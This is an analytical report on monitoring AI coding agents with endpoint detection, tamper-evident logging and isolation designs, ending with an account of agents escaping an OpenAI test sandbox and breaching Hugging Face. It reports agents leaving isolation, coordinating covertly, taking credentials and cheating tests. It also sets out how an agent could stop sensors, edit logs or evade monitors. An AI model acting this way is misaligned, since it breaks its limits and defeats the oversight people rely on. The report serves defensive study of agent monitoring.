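Intezer reports that AI-related alerts rose by 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026. Elsewhere Fishbein writes that they grew 18-fold in six months, and does not reconcile the two figures. The 685% figure is more reliable because Intezer limited it to months when its reporting was stable across regions. But Fishbein uses it in one place for the number of alerts and in another for their share of all alerts. If it refers to the number, part of the rise could have come from customers Intezer added during this period.

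Intezer's software passed 5.4% of the AI-related alerts to a human analyst and closed 81.7% automatically, although it had judged only 79.8% to be benign. It therefore closed at least 1.9% of the alerts, roughly 1,400, despite having judged them suspicious or malicious. Fishbein does not say how many of those were genuine risks.

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) is the source of the company's figure of 2.5 times as many leads from agents as from people. CrowdStrike has also described the figure as leads from agents growing 2.5 times as fast, which is a different claim. Neither claim includes the number of sessions that produced the leads.

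### Why rare misbehaviour produces mostly false alarms

None of these companies gives a false-alarm rate per session, and small differences in that rate matter a great deal. If a company's agents ran 10,000 sessions a day and one in 100,000 were harmful, a harmful session would occur about once every ten days. If detection caught 90% of them, analysts would see a true alarm about every 11 days.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the analysts also see about 100 false alarms a day, or roughly 1,100 for every true alarm. Lowering the rate to 0.01% reduces this to one false alarm a day, or about 11 for every true alarm.

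The general formula is

false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − p) / (d × p)

where f is the false-alarm rate, d is the share of harmful sessions detected and p is the share of sessions that are harmful. Better detection barely helps the ratio. Catching every harmful session would only reduce the 1,100 to 1,000. The frequency of harm matters as much as the false-alarm rate, because if one session in 1,000 were harmful, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce only 11 false alarms per true one. No public study appears to have measured that frequency for companies' own agents.

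Security researchers have long known about this problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, credits Stefan Axelsson with arguing in 2000 that intrusion detection needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher thinks the field still doesn't clearly understand how low that rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports the same problem in a model built to spot malicious commands. The model produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they later traced to the rarity of real attacks. They preferred to keep the extra alarms and have analysts sift through them, because tuning the model further risked missing attacks.

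Many EDR rules judge individual events, so limiting false alerts to 0.01% of sessions requires a much lower error rate per event. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded agent sessions that averaged about 3,500 system events each. If errors were independent, a company with similar sessions would have to keep false alerts to about one in 35 million events.

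### Exempting known agents

The quickest way to reduce false alarms is to exempt agents the company has approved, and The Hacker News, in its account of the Sophos study, recommends keeping these exemptions narrow. An exemption can cover only a known agent's child processes, its working folder, or downloads from reputable sources, while the credential rules stay on for everyone. An exemption based on the download's source would have let Codex fetch its installer without letting Cursor write the start-up script.

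Any such exemption needs a way to recognise the agent. Behaviour alone is not enough, so Canale and Soulis rely on identifying the software and the remote service, which is not always possible. When an AI provider shares its network addresses with other companies, their detector must use Windows' temporary record of address lookups, which lasts one to five minutes. Most agents also let the user send model traffic through a different service by changing one setting.

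Identifying an agent perfectly would still not show whether it was behaving well. An agent that has read planted instructions is still the same signed program, so its exemption still applies. In Intezer's data, agents launched with their permission checks off were the largest single source of false positives, and Fishbein also considers those agents the main risk. A company that exempted whatever triggered the most false alerts would therefore stop monitoring the agents with the fewest restraints.

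Suppose exemptions at the invented company removed 90% of the false alarms and half of the true ones. If the original false-alarm rate was 1%, analysts would now see 10 false alarms a day, or about 220 for each true alarm. That ratio is five times better than before, but the company would catch only 45% of harmful sessions, down from 90%. It could easily mistake the drop in alerts for better detection.

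### Rules for outcomes

The alternative is to leave outcome rules on for approved agents too, as Elastic advises after its ambiguous case on a developer's Mac. These rules raise many alerts. Credential access, a typical outcome to watch for, was also the largest category of blocks in the Sophos study. Supporters of the outcome view deal with this partly by changing what counts as a false alarm. Intezer's figures give about 5,000 other alerts for each confirmed attack, but only about 16 noise alerts for each useful one if risks count as true alarms too. Supporters can reasonably prefer the second count, since an agent that dumps every stored password has exposed them whatever it was trying to do. But a company that uses this count has to be willing to investigate developers' ordinary shortcuts as security problems.

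More precise outcome rules could help. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a monitor from Google that follows sensitive data across several steps. The monitor runs each of the agent's commands in a disposable copy of the file system, records the system calls and holds any network requests. It uses the system calls to work out which files the command read, copied or tried to upload. If the company's policy allows those actions, the monitor makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

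In the researchers' example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report to an outside site. When the agent copies a confidential inventory over the report, Tether marks the report as sensitive and blocks the same upload command if the agent repeats it. Tether does not need information about the agent's intent, but someone must have marked the inventory as confidential at the start.

Sistla and colleagues tested the Tether monitor on two sets of recorded software tasks, with 344 harmful runs and 1,590 harmless ones in total. Tether blocked every harmful run within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. The scope excludes attacks that break no rule about data or access, and actions that pass through background services or databases, which Tether cannot follow in detail. Some false blocks occur because Tether treats data as having moved between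 two files whenever a script reads one and then writes the other.

Those are good results for a test of this kind, but the same error rates would be unworkable at the invented company. Tether would interrupt 230 to 500 harmless sessions a day. Even if it caught every harmful session, there would be 2,300 to 5,000 false alarms for each one caught. A company could probably reduce false alarms by adapting the policy to its own work, though the tests do not show by how much.

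Generic rules did much worse in King and colleagues' tests. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen harmful session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The default rules of Falco, a widely used open-source monitor for Linux, scored about 0.57. Falco's makers designed those rules for servers, and some of the attacks left little trace in system calls, so the result doesn't directly apply to commercial EDR products. It does suggest that companies should test their existing rules on agents before relying on them.

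### Correlating several events

Analysts can also wait for several signs in the same session before raising an alarm. Suppose the invented company has two rules, each with a 1% false-alarm rate and 90% detection. If their errors were independent and an alarm required both rules to fire, the false-alarm rate would drop to 0.01% and detection to 81%. Analysts would see about 12 false alarms for each true one, compared with 1,100 for one rule.

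False alarms from such rules are rarely independent, because one ordinary task can trigger several rules. A developer who wants to reach a local program from outside needs a tunnel and may also want a start-up item to keep it running. If half of the harmless sessions that triggered the first rule also triggered the second, the ratio would be about 620 to one. The choice of rules therefore matters more than their number. Few jobs require an agent both to create a start-up item and to stop the sensor, so harmless work would rarely trigger rules for both.

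Correlation also misses an agent whose only wrong action is to put a script in the start-up folder, because there is no second event to correlate it with. A company would therefore still need single-outcome rules of the kind Elastic prefers.

### Sensors that link events to the task

The remaining approach gives the analyst the missing context. AgentSight, AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden all use eBPF to connect system events to an agent, but in different ways.

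AgentSight infers the link by matching the model's replies to later events. AgentLoupe instead labels each request, which it recognises by keywords in OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats. Labels would soon spread to much of the machine if every file an agent touched passed them on forever, so AgentLoupe starts a new label with each independent request and keeps only a cross-reference to the old one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that labels may still spread too far.

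Agent-Warden does not link events to the task, so its marks can show that a script came from the agent but not which request led to it. When a child process ends, its mark passes to the process that started it, even if that process never used the child's output. The tool also misses programs that change a file through memory instead of through ordinary read and write calls.

| Sensor | What it has to trust | How its makers tested detection or tracing |
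|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | The kernel; its probes in the agent's encryption library; matches by timing and text; the second model's judgement | Three case studies, one of them an attack |
| AgentLoupe | The kernel; similar probes; its keywords and rules for passing on labels; a second model's judgement | Two staged attacks |
| Agent-Warden | The kernel; the privileged program that loads it; a correct list of which processes are agents | One scripted scenario, repeated 30 times in each of four set-ups |

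Zheng and colleagues' other two case studies covered an agent stuck in a loop and a team of six agents interfering with one another. Cui and colleagues' tool, Agent-Warden, reproduced the expected chain of events in all 120 runs, but every run used the same scenario. This shows that the tool is consistent but gives little evidence of how it would handle varied work. None of the three teams reports a false-alarm rate on ordinary sessions, so their tests cannot show that task context solves the problem of telling misbehaviour from ordinary work.

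King and colleagues provide better evidence that context helps. They recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code in fresh containers, some with attacks planted in tools, files, web pages or the user's own request. For each session they kept the system calls, the transcript and the list of tools offered to the agent. They trained or prompted ten detectors with the system calls alone, the application records alone, or both.

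All ten detectors did best with both kinds of record when the test included familiar types of attack, and seven of the ten did when it used types they had not seen. One standard machine-learning method scored 0.750 with system calls alone and 0.850 with both. But the best score on unfamiliar attacks, 0.922, came from a small language model that used only system calls.

System calls and application records were useful for detecting different attacks. When a tool quietly read credentials and wrote them to a log, detectors averaged 0.976 using system calls and 0.586 using application records, because the theft never appeared in the transcript. When planted text changed what an agent retrieved and reported, detectors scored 0.906 using application records and 0.703 using system calls.

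A detector can rank most harmful sessions above most harmless ones and still put hundreds of harmless sessions near the top, so these scores do not show how many false alarms a company would see. In these recordings, the typical harmful session made much the same system calls as the typical harmless one, and the detectors had to separate them by the extreme cases. Some of what the detectors learned was also specific to Claude Code. On a different agent, one detector's score fell to 0.662, mainly because it relied on the number of temporary files, which Claude Code always creates and the other agent often does not.

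### Whether the stated task can be trusted

Task context reduces false alarms only if it can be grounds for dismissing an alert. For example, a request for a program that opens at login would be grounds for dismissing an alert about the start-up folder. But if the agent supplied the explanation, the company is again relying on the agent's account of its own behaviour.

In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) tested a harness that makes this dependence easy to measure. Before the model can run a shell command, it must give a reason and choose one of seven types, such as collecting information, changing something or cleaning up. The harness runs the command, compares the files before and after, and records whether the effects contradict the declared type. It catches a false statement, for example, when a command declared as read-only changes a file.

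The researchers gave two open-weight models programming tasks that they could complete only by cheating. The models cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. The harness's journal exposed 44 of these, or 90%, and in all 44 the model had disclosed the cheating in its stated reasons. One model wrote that it would replace a formula with a table of expected answers to pass the tests. The comparison with observed effects found contradictions in only 3 runs, all among those the models had disclosed. If the models had given plausible false reasons, the comparison might have exposed 3 of the 49 runs.

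The design partly explains the result. Most of the cheating was code tailored to the faulty tests, which the models wrote with a file-editing tool. The harness assigns the type for that tool, so the models made no claim that the effects could contradict. Requiring a declared type for file edits would not help much, since a model can truthfully declare that it is changing code and still be cheating. A foothold is easier to check, because a new start-up item contradicts a claim to be only reading files.

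The user's request is a better source than the agent's reasons, because a person wrote it. AgentSight and AgentLoupe can read the request without the harness's log, but they read it from traffic that the harness assembles. The harness combines the request with standing instructions, earlier messages and the contents of files and web pages, and marks which text came from the user. A compromised harness could mark text it inserted as the user's. The company could avoid this problem by storing a copy of the request when the user submits it.

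Comparing an agent's actions with the user's request can also reveal a deviation when the agent has been misled. In AgentLoupe's trial with the planted instruction file, the user in the second session had asked an ordinary question, and the reviewing model reported that the command did not match it. That comparison did not depend on the agent giving honest reasons.

Even an authentic request rarely settles everything an agent was allowed to do. "Set up the nightly report" justifies a scheduled task, but it does not establish whether the task may send data to an outside address. A cautious company could let a stored request clear an alert only when it clearly asks for the flagged act. The agent's own reasons could add to suspicion but never reduce it. These rules would leave more false alarms than trusting the agent fully, but they would prevent the agent from clearing an alert by explaining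 its actions.

### What labelled data would settle

Deciding between the outcome view and the intent view requires sessions already known to be misbehaviour or ordinary work, from agents authorised to use the machines they run on. King and colleagues' collection is the closest so far, but outsiders planted its attacks or users asked for them, so it does not cover agents that misbehave on their own initiative. Its sessions also ran in small containers, which are unlike a developer's laptop.

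The harmless sessions would need to be numerous and come from real work. If a detector raises no false alarms in 30,000 harmless sessions, we can say with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below about 0.01%. The larger of Tether's two sets had 1,372 harmless runs, so even a result with no false alarms could not have established a rate below about 0.2%.

Far fewer harmful sessions are needed. About 400 of each type would be enough to estimate a 90% detection rate to within three percentage points. They should include sessions with a single harmful act and sessions in which the agent gives a convincing but false reason for its harmful actions.

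People who know the request and the full outcome should label the sessions without seeing which alerts fired. They would need separate labels for requested acts, harmless unrequested acts, dangerous shortcuts and deliberate misbehaviour. With Intezer's three categories, two researchers could agree on everything that happened in a session and still disagree on whether the alert was false.

Researchers could then set every detector to the same false-alarm rate and compare those that use endpoint events alone, those that add the stored request, and those that add both the request and the agent's reasons. If endpoint events alone caught most harmful sessions at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, companies would have little reason to buy intent monitoring. A large gain from the stored request would support the intent view without requiring trust in the agent. If the gain came only from the agent's reasons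 and disappeared when agents lied, those reasons would mainly help catch agents that were not hiding anything.

Tests that use planted misbehaviour cannot show how often agents misbehave in practice. Estimating that rate would require reviewing a random sample of sessions, including those that set off no alert. If one session in 100,000 were harmful, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful session.

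## Whether the sensor and its logs survive a hostile agent

Every detection rate so far assumes that the sensor keeps running and its records stay intact. An agent trying to hide the script in the start-up folder might stop the sensor first or edit the log afterwards. Its success would depend mainly on its privileges.

Tamper resistance prevents changes to the sensor or its logs, while tamper evidence lets someone notice them afterwards. Microsoft lists controls that stop an attacker from ending Defender's processes or changing its settings, and separately lists alerts for tampering, such as "Possible sensor tampering in memory". An alert that an hour of events has disappeared gives the company a reason to investigate but does not recover the events.

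### The privilege ladder

The table shows what an agent could interfere with at five levels of privilege. Each row adds to the one above.

| Agent's privilege | What it could interfere with | Records the company can still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The harness log and the user's own files | Sensor records, system logs and anything stored off the machine |
| Administrator | System logs and unprotected sensors | Records from a protected sensor; anything stored off the machine |
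| Kernel | Every sensor on that machine | Events that left the machine earlier; hypervisor and network records |
| Control plane | Other machines and their logging settings | Copies in a store under a separate account |
| Monitoring service's administrator | Sensor settings and the central records | Copies that a different administrator controls and nobody can rewrite |

A coding agent usually starts with an ordinary user's permissions, which are often enough to edit the harness log. Operating systems protect their own logs better. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that they restrict who can write to the logs or allow only additions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre wants similar protection to stop agents from tampering with their logs. The endpoint sensor normally runs under a system account,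 so its records remain good evidence of what the agent did.

Administrator rights would normally let a program stop most services and edit most logs, so Windows gives security products extra protection. According to Microsoft's *Protecting anti-malware services*, Windows reads information from a driver supplied by the vendor, registers the vendor's service and starts it as a protected process. Unprotected programs then cannot insert code into the process or write to its memory. The process can load outside code libraries only if they carry an approved signature.

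Tamper protection also blocks changes to Defender's settings. Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection* warns that a blocked change may appear to succeed. An agent could therefore report in good faith that it had switched off a protection that was still on. Microsoft says a local administrator on a Mac can change the tamper protection setting unless the company that manages the Mac enforces it centrally.

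Signed configuration stops an agent from passing off a weaker policy as the company's, because administrator rights on one laptop do not let the agent produce a valid signature. In the process that Dark Reading's *Tamper Protection Arrives for Microsoft Defender ATP* describes, an administrator sets the policy in a central console, Microsoft's service signs it, and each machine checks the signature.

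These protections do not always hold. In AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Tampering Certification Test 2025* (2025), testers tried to disable nine security products on Windows. Six, including Defender for Endpoint, resisted every attempt, but the testers managed to tamper with the other three. Vendors had applied for the test, so products that no vendor submitted may well do worse. The testers also worked only from outside the kernel, so a pass is little evidence that a product would resist tampering from inside it.

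An agent that runs code in the kernel can change what the kernel reports, so data from any sensor on that machine may be unreliable, even if the sensor uses eBPF or runs as a protected process. To keep malware out of the kernel, Microsoft recommends separate rules on which drivers Windows may load. If those rules fail, investigators can rely on events the sensor sent off the machine before the agent reached the kernel, and on records made outside the machine.

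An agent with control-plane access may not need to tamper with the sensor, because it could delete the machine or start another one without a sensor. Its permissions might also let it switch off the cloud audit log, so the company needs a copy in an account that those permissions don't cover.

The security team's own console is at the top. Microsoft lets administrators exempt machines from tamper protection or suspend it while they fix a problem. An agent with an administrator account could do the same, and signed configuration would not stop it because the signature would be genuine. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points to two controls in NIST's security catalogue, one for separating duties and one for protecting audit information. For a monitoring service, this means whoever can switch off a sensor should not also be able to delete the record of doing so.

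Agents can skip rungs, for example by finding a cloud key among the developer's files.

### Moving records out of reach

Sensors often hold events in a queue before storing or sending them. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) calls the delay between a system call and its log entry the tamper window. An attacker who gains full control during that window could alter the queue. Forwarding events immediately to a separate store shortens the time they exist only on the machine, but does not eliminate it.

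Some research systems make the machine wait while they write each event to storage that nobody can rewrite, so a hostile agent has no time to alter the record before it is saved. Zhao and colleagues object that this slows busy machines considerably and requires special hardware.

Their own system, Nitro, tries to make an attacker's changes to the log detectable. It uses eBPF to compute a short authentication code for each event inside the kernel, and replaces the secret key after each use. An attacker who later takes control finds only the newest key, which cannot produce valid codes for earlier events. An auditor who kept the original secret can recompute the codes and compare them with those in the log.

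SealFS, described in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023), similarly guarantees that an auditor can authenticate everything logged from start-up until the malicious code gains higher privileges.

Tamper evidence is of limited use if the logging system loses events on its own. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, existing systems lost between 31% and 98% of events under heavy load, while Nitro lost almost none. An investigator looking for the start-up script would still be missing the event, even if they knew that a full buffer had dropped it rather than the agent.

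*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that sends its records to an outside ledger, which accepts additions but no changes or deletions. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has confirmed the record, which adds about a quarter of a second. File accesses don't wait for confirmation, so an attacker who took over the recording machine could still erase the last few seconds of file records. This is a sensible compromise, because a company can often restore a file but cannot recall data that has left.

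Write-once storage also preserves false records. An agent that takes control of the recorder can add invented events, and Abdollahi and colleagues offer no guarantee for anything recorded after the takeover. The investigator therefore has to work out when the takeover happened, preferably from a source the agent did not control. The company should also check who can shorten the storage period or close the account.

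### How a hash chain shows a deletion

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable even in ordinary storage. *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026) uses one to protect agent logs and credits Schneier and Kelsey with an early cryptographic design for secure logging on untrusted machines.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. In a chained log, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the hash before it:

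hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Here are three entries from the developer's laptop, with invented two-character hashes in place of real ones.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:30, the coding agent starts a shell | None | A1 |
| 2 | 14:32, the shell writes a script to the start-up folder | A1 | B7 |
| 3 | 14:35, the shell exits | B7 | C4 |

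Suppose the agent deletes entry 2. Entry 3 still gives B7 as the previous hash, but the entry before it now has the hash A1, so the check fails. The agent could rewrite entry 3 to refer to A1, but this would change entry 3's own hash from C4 to, say, D9. A company that had stored C4 out of the agent's reach would notice that the log no longer ended with that hash.

Without that stored copy, the rewritten log would pass. A log from which the agent had only removed entry 3 would also pass, because any beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) acknowledges that its own audit log has this limit. Anyone who controls both the log and the program that checks it can rewrite the chain from any point, so an auditor needs the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source.

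Zhang's recorder uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single top hash remains. This lets an auditor check one entry among 10,000 with only 14 hashes. In one test, Zhang logged five actions and then altered the third directly in the database. The altered entry no longer matched the original top hash.

A log can be missing events even when its chain is intact. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because it can protect only the events that reach it. Zhang's recorder stores what agents report having done, without checking whether they did it. It also omits the actions it rejects, so a security team reading the log would not see that an agent had repeatedly attempted forbidden actions.

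### Sensors outside the agent's machine

A sensor can avoid the agent's kernel by running outside the agent's virtual machine. The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, reads the machine's memory and processor state. *RealmEye* (2026) traces this method, called virtual machine introspection, to a 2003 proposal by Garfinkel and Rosenblum.

*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives three reasons why monitoring a virtual machine from its hypervisor works against intruders. Code in the virtual machine cannot modify the hypervisor's code, the hypervisor can inspect the machine's whole state, and it can capture code that the machine issues. But the hypervisor reads raw memory, so the monitoring software must work out which bytes represent a process or an open file. An agent that broke out of the virtual machine and into the hypervisor could also reach the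 sensor.

Monitoring that reads memory from the hypervisor does not work on confidential virtual machines, which customers use to protect their data from the cloud operator. The hardware prevents the hypervisor from reading these machines' memory, including that of any agent running inside them.

Abdollahi and colleagues avoid this problem by using two confidential virtual machines, one for the agent and one for its supervisor. The agent's machine has no usable disk or network connection of its own, so its file and network requests go through the supervisor's machine, which checks and logs them. Even an agent that controlled its own kernel could not change those logs without also breaking into the supervisor's machine.

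The trusted hardware also provides attestation, a signed statement of the software a machine started with. An outsider can use it to check that the expected supervisor produced the log, but not that the supervisor has remained secure since startup. No commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available, so the researchers measured performance on a development board that imitates those features in software.

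*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) runs the agent in an ordinary virtual machine with no network card. The agent can reach the outside only through a program on the host, which sends each request to a separate signing service for approval and recording. The system stops the virtual machine if it cannot save an essential record, so disabling the recorder would not let the agent continue unobserved.

Ghosh's first version keeps the signing service on the same host. In a development set-up, the service may also share a user account with other programs, which could then reach its key, although the agent in the virtual machine could not. The system also does not record everything inside the virtual machine. A script in that machine's start-up folder might leave no record, but it would disappear with the machine.

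NVIDIA puts monitoring on a data processing unit, a separate processor inside the server. NVIDIA says the sensor stays invisible to attackers even if they compromise the host, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product. A company would still need to protect the account that administers that processor.

### What the designs take for granted

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, assume that agents can attack any security mechanism and will eventually become malicious. ClawLess intercepts the agent's system calls and checks them against a policy. But ClawLess is itself a security mechanism, and the researchers assume that its monitor and hardware have no vulnerabilities. They concede that no such software or hardware exists, and try to keep the trusted part small.

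ClawLess relies on gVisor, which places a second kernel between the agent and Linux. Lu and colleagues count one published vulnerability in gVisor over ten years, compared with 37 in Docker, the widely used container software. Such counts also depend on how many people have searched for flaws, which weakens the comparison. Abdollahi and colleagues cite research that documented vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code. Lu and colleagues report no measurements, so their paper gives no evidence of how well ClawLess would withstand a capable agent.

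Zhang states more clearly that the recorder defends only against untrusted agents, not against a "privileged platform adversary" with full control of the operating system. Such an adversary could stop the recorder, change the stored events and rebuild the Merkle tree. Zhang calls the recorder a kernel, but it runs as an ordinary program. Unless the user restricts access, an agent running under the same account might therefore be able to edit the recorder's database without full control of the computer.

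The designs compare as follows.

| Design | What it treats as hostile or untrusted | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Warden, from Cui and colleagues | The agent's software | The Linux kernel, the hardware and the program that loads the tool |
| ClawLess, from Lu and colleagues | The agent, its software and code it downloads | Its monitor and the hardware |
| The recorder in "Right to History", from Zhang | Agents and outside tools | The recorder, the hardware and anyone with full control of the operating system |
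| Airlock, from Abdollahi and colleagues | The agent, its kernel and the host | The hardware, its firmware and the supervisor's machine |
| Tracekit Box, from Ghosh | Everything inside the virtual machine | The host, its operator and the signing service |

Agent-Warden's assumptions suit a coding agent that runs under an ordinary account. They are much less safe if the developer gives the agent administrator rights, which on Linux can often lead to control of the kernel. Airlock assumes the least about the agent's machine and the host, but it protects only what passes through the supervisor.

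### Evasion that leaves the log intact

An agent may be able to escape detection without damaging anything. The sensor would report that it was healthy, and every hash would match.

An agent can avoid the sensor by acting in ways the sensor does not record. Agent-Warden, for example, has such blind spots. A second source, such as a network log, may record some of what the sensor misses.

An agent can also blend in with normal work. Bao and colleagues' scheduled task may be a nightly backup or a foothold, and it looks the same in a tamper-proof log as in an ordinary one. Protecting the log preserves the evidence for an investigator but does not make the task look suspicious.

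Reputable services create a similar problem, because the company has already approved the destination. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of authorised services from their guarantees. Ghosh concedes the same limit for Tracekit Box, which controls which hosts an agent may contact but not what it sends them.

Finally, an agent may act where no sensor runs, such as on an unmanaged laptop or a new cloud machine. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report about an agent in a training sandbox that reached an outside chatbot by a route its network filter did not cover. A company can find some unmonitored machines by comparing the control plane's list of running machines with the list of reporting sensors, but this would miss machines that belong to somebody else.

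### Whether independent layers add up

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes weaknesses that METR found in laboratories' monitoring during its 2026 exercises. Under the layered view, however, an agent would still have to defeat every independent layer at once.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of defeating each of three layers. If those chances are independent, it defeats all three in one attempt out of 1,000. But if one administrator account can switch off all the layers, and the agent has a 2% chance of obtaining it, the overall chance rises to about 2.1%, or one in 48. Adding a fourth layer under the same account would reduce this only to about 2.0%. The company would reduce the risk far more by dividing control of the layers among separate accounts.

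A single compromise can defeat two layers of defense if they share infrastructure. A container and a host sensor both depend on the host's kernel, so an agent that escaped the container through a kernel flaw might also gain control of the sensor. Staff may also sign in to the log store and the security console through one identity service, so an agent that compromised that service might reach both. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised infrastructure outside their test environment, so companies cannot assume that shared services are beyond an agent's reach.

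To check whether its layers are independent, a company could list the accounts, machines and software that could disable each one. Anything that appears under several layers is a shared weakness. The list should include password recovery methods, since a separate administrator account offers little protection if the agent can read the email account used to reset the administrator's password.

The defender usually has a time advantage, because an agent that starts with an ordinary account has to gain privileges before it can disable the sensor. If records are forwarded immediately, those of its first steps may already be out of reach by then. The agent would also have to compromise the outside store, or avoid creating a suspicious record while gaining privileges. This advantage shrinks if the company gives the agent administrator rights at the start, because the agent can then skip those early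 steps.

### A fair test

AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation 2026* (2026) offers a starting point. Testers ran a 14-step attack against products set to detect without blocking, and assessed how much noise the products produced. But AV-Comparatives publicly lists only the products that earn certification, as it does for tamper resistance, so buyers cannot tell whether a missing product failed or never took part.

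A better test would start an AI agent on each rung of the ladder in turn, inside an isolated copy of a company network. The testers would ask it to carry out a harmless marked action, such as placing a dummy script in a start-up folder, and to keep the action out of the company's records. They would keep their own record of events on equipment the agent could not reach. If the agent instead had to gain kernel privileges itself and failed, the testers would not learn what the logs would have shown had it succeeded.

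The testers would score resistance and evidence separately. For resistance, they would count how often the agent stopped the sensor, changed its settings or altered a stored event. For evidence, they would measure how often the security team noticed, how long it took, and what share of the events before the takeover remained available and verifiable. An agent that completed the marked action without triggering an alert or damaging any record would count as evasion, not tampering.

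Testers should repeat the test with separate administrator accounts and with shared ones, to measure how much of the protection depends on that separation. Some runs should contain only ordinary disruptions, such as sensor updates, lost connections and deleted virtual machines, because people would soon ignore alerts from a product that treated each of these as tampering.

The results should cover every product, including those that failed, and state how many attempts the agents made. If agents fail to tamper with a product in 30 independent attempts, their true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success, and the test would have to be repeated for a more capable model.

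## Detection in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Most of the evidence so far comes from staged tests and vendors' statistics, but the intrusion at Hugging Face shows how two security teams coped with misbehaving agents they had not planned for. It began at OpenAI, which was running ExploitGym, a hacking test created by others, with reduced safeguards to measure what its models could do. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had made contact through a message board they improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

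The agents left their sandbox, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Signals and responses

The times in the last column of the table are measured from 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the time OpenAI gives for the first confirmed disclosure of internal data from a Hugging Face production machine.

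| Date | Signal | Response | Time from the first breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An OpenAI monitoring tool reports a port sweep in the research network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 14 days before |
| 5 July | A package server has failed, and responders find an account that nobody authorised | OpenAI rebuilds the server and revokes credentials; cyber tests resume on 7 July | 5 days before |
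| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's security tools produce signals of the intrusion | Hugging Face cuts off access on 13 July | At most 58 hours after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected | 5 days after |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool reports unusual calls to the service that manages identities and permissions | OpenAI investigates and stops the ExploitGym runs | 8 days after |
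| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | The companies compare evidence and connect the two cases | 9 days after |

OpenAI therefore learned of its agents' likely role nine days after the breach and 23 days after the port-sweep alert. Hugging Face shut the agents out much faster. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later corrected its figures to about four and a half days for the whole campaign and two and a half inside its systems.

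The port sweep, the discovery of the account, the breach and the alert about identity calls all fell on a Saturday or Sunday.

Detection can fail because a system does not record an event, because staff do not recognise what the record means, or because they recognise it and do not act. New sensors fix only the first of these failures. All three happened in this intrusion, but missing records were the smallest problem.

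### Alerts that did not stop the tests

On 26 June, agents running ExploitGym gained administrator control of the internal server from which they installed software packages, and created two accounts on it. The alert the next day was for a port sweep, a systematic search for services that accept connections. The responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

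OpenAI does not explain that advice. One likely reason is that ExploitGym tests hacking, so a port sweep looked like something it would naturally produce. If so, this is a problem for the intent view, because knowing the task made the alert less alarming to the responders. They needed to compare the sweep with the task's limits as well as its subject, and those limits required the agents to stay isolated.

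Responders did not find an unauthorised account until 5 July, nearly nine days after the agents had created the first one. They were examining the server because heavy agent traffic had made it fail. An ordinary foothold rule, such as an alert for new administrator accounts, could have prompted them to look on 26 June.

OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. Agents reached the internet again about 47 hours after the rebuilt server started running. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Yet an internal team had seen activity on the board in late May, and responders had identified the board on 27 June. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) reports that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

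Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The attacking agents came from later runs, and OpenAI says the main model had trained while the message board and a route to the internet were available. Stopping the run would not have removed what the model had learned, but it could have led responders to the unauthorised accounts a week earlier.

### Signals that nobody connected in time

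Hugging Face's staff took too long to understand what they were seeing, but acted once they did. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security telemetry, and that correlating several signals exposed the compromise.

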